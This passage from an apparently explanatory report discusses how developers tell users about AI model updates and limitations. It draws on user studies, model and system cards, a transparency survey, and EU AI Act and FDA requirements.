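| There is a new weakness where users trust the model | Warn users before the update reaches them, or keep the old version |
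| There are too few cases to tell | Drop the figure. Keep the warning if the possible harm is serious |

Users may keep acting on a warning from memory after it is deleted from the screen, so deleting it isn't enough. Biswas and colleagues found that people are slow to update their beliefs about an AI. Lessons like IntegrAI's are chosen to correct the habits people had before training. If the training worked, people no longer have those habits, so a second round of lessons needs new data on users as well as on the model.

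Bansal doubts that developers can retrain users after every update. Updates may be frequent, they can change the model's errors in many places at once, and the changes may be impossible to summarise in terms people understand. He sees compatible updates as a way to reduce the retraining users need. For a team with limited time, it probably makes sense to combine several small improvements into one release, so that users have to relearn the model only once.

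### Telling existing users what changed

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested different ways of showing people an update. Their 280 participants watched an agent move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. The system then offered an updated agent that fitted the corrections better, though, as the researchers told participants, it could still be worse overall. Over five rounds, most participants saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep, while a control group only heard that the agent had been updated.

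People compared the two agents on the same board as before, on a random board, or on the board where the agents' scores differed most. The last was best for judging the agents' general performance. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the greatest difference kept the better agent 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% of the time for people who saw the original board. When the update was an improvement, the choice between these two boards made little difference.

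The researchers appear to have treated each person's several choices as independent, so the result is less certain than their $p$-values suggest. Still, a 31-point gap is large. People were about equally satisfied with all three kinds of demonstration, and those who saw the original board rated it higher for showing what their feedback had changed. A developer who chose between release notes by asking users which they liked could easily choose the less useful one.

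For a classifier, the equivalent would be to show users a few cases from the subgroup where the old and new versions differ most. A doctor might see three elderly patients whom the old model classified correctly but the new one misclassifies. A few examples don't show how common such errors are, so she also needs a count of them. Solomon and colleagues tested neither counts nor written descriptions, and their lava-avoiding agent is very different from a medical classifier.

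### What developers publish

Developers already publish documents that could carry this information, such as model cards and system cards. System cards usually cover a whole product, including its safeguards. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 requirements from ethical guidelines and other sources and checked whether ten model cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, met them. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models that were popular at the time.

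All ten cards described the quality of the data, training process or results. Four of the five praised cards recommended ways for users to reduce risks. But the researchers found no card that explained how the developers kept the model accurate over time, or which factors affected its accuracy. The second omission is more surprising, because the original design for model cards has a section for those factors, and a behaviour description would go there. Ten cards are a small sample, and the usual reader of a model card is a developer who wants to build with the model and can run her own tests.

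Ordinary users mostly don't know that these documents exist. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy:

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Think current transparency reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |

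Better publicity would solve only part of the problem, because users who knew of system cards also rated them as less useful than builders did. These invented statements, modelled on the kinds of information that model and system cards contain, suggest why:

| Statement | Who could act on it | What a user would still need |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scores 88% on graduate-level science questions." | A developer choosing a model | Its accuracy on questions like hers |
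| "The model did not reach our threshold for help with biological weapons." | A regulator or auditor | Nothing, as it doesn't affect how she uses the answers |
| "The training data ends in March." | A developer, and a user who sees the implication | Advice to look up anything more recent |
| "Not intended for medical diagnosis." | A user deciding whether to ask | Which health questions it can answer reliably |
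| "Without web search, the model invented a source in 12 of 100 legal questions." | A user about to rely on a citation | Nothing |

The statement about weapons may be the most important in the table, since it could affect whether a laboratory should release the model. It is a mistake to expect one document to serve both auditors and users. A system card could keep its technical results and begin with a page of behaviour descriptions, but these descriptions would be better placed in the product, where people make their decisions.

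Smith and colleagues also found that what people want depends on the situation. Only 12% of users put limits on what the AI should be used for among their three most useful features when the scenario was a low-stakes search for information, compared with 44% when it was a question about health. This supports showing limits when a conversation turns to a risky subject instead of in a standing notice, although the survey measured only what people said they would find useful.

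### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act includes duties to inform and train people, but most of the duties about a particular model don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

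Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, already applies. It originally required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they now have to take measures to help staff develop it, such as role-specific training or internal guidance. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) adds that they needn't guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. A general course on AI may therefore be enough, even if it covers none of the weaknesses of the models that staff use.

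Articles 13, 14 and 26 come closer to behaviour descriptions and onboarding. In the Act as adopted in 2024, they contain these duties for high-risk systems:

| Article | Who must act | What people must be able to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 13, instructions for use | The supplier | The organisation using the system must receive its purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also cover maintenance and any changes planned in advance. |
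| 14, human oversight | The supplier, and the organisation for measures left to it | The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard its output. |
| 26, duties of deployers | The organisation using the system | Overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at work, and people subject to certain decisions must learn that AI is involved. |

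Article 13 covers much of what a good behaviour description needs, but the supplier owes the information to the hospital, not to each doctor. The hospital has to pass it on in a usable form, which the student developers in the study by Nahar and colleagues mostly failed to do. According to Mondaq, organisations must still make sure that overseers are competent. None of the three articles specifies a test of whether users have understood what they were told. A supplier could run one as evidence that its oversight measures work. Steinmetz and colleagues require testing with users for the highest rating on their scale.

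The dates also leave a gap for older systems. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A diagnostic model that a private clinic buys in early 2028 might never be covered if it gets only minor updates. Even a minor update can change which answers the doctor should trust, as in the example of her elderly patients.

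### Guidance on medical AI in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Its guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it when they seek approval. Under guidance from December 2024, manufacturers can have certain future changes to an AI device authorised in advance if they explain how they will test the changes and inform users about them. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommended that labelling describe a device's known limitations and its performance in different groups of patients.

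The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors goes further on testing than the European articles. For devices where mistakes in use could cause serious harm, it recommends that manufacturers watch representative users carry out the critical tasks, and question them where necessary to see whether they understand essential information. This testing mainly shows whether people can use a device safely at launch, so it won't show whether a hospital's staff have noticed an update two years later. Manufacturers should check for later versions of all three documents.

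A hospital can check for itself whether an announcement of changed descriptions worked. It could show each doctor ten recent cases, five of them from a subgroup whose description has changed, and ask whether she expects the model to get each one right. Ten answers are too few to judge one doctor, but 30 doctors would give 150 answers about the changed subgroup. If most of the doctors still expect the old failures, the announcement didn't work, even if they all clicked to confirm they had read it.
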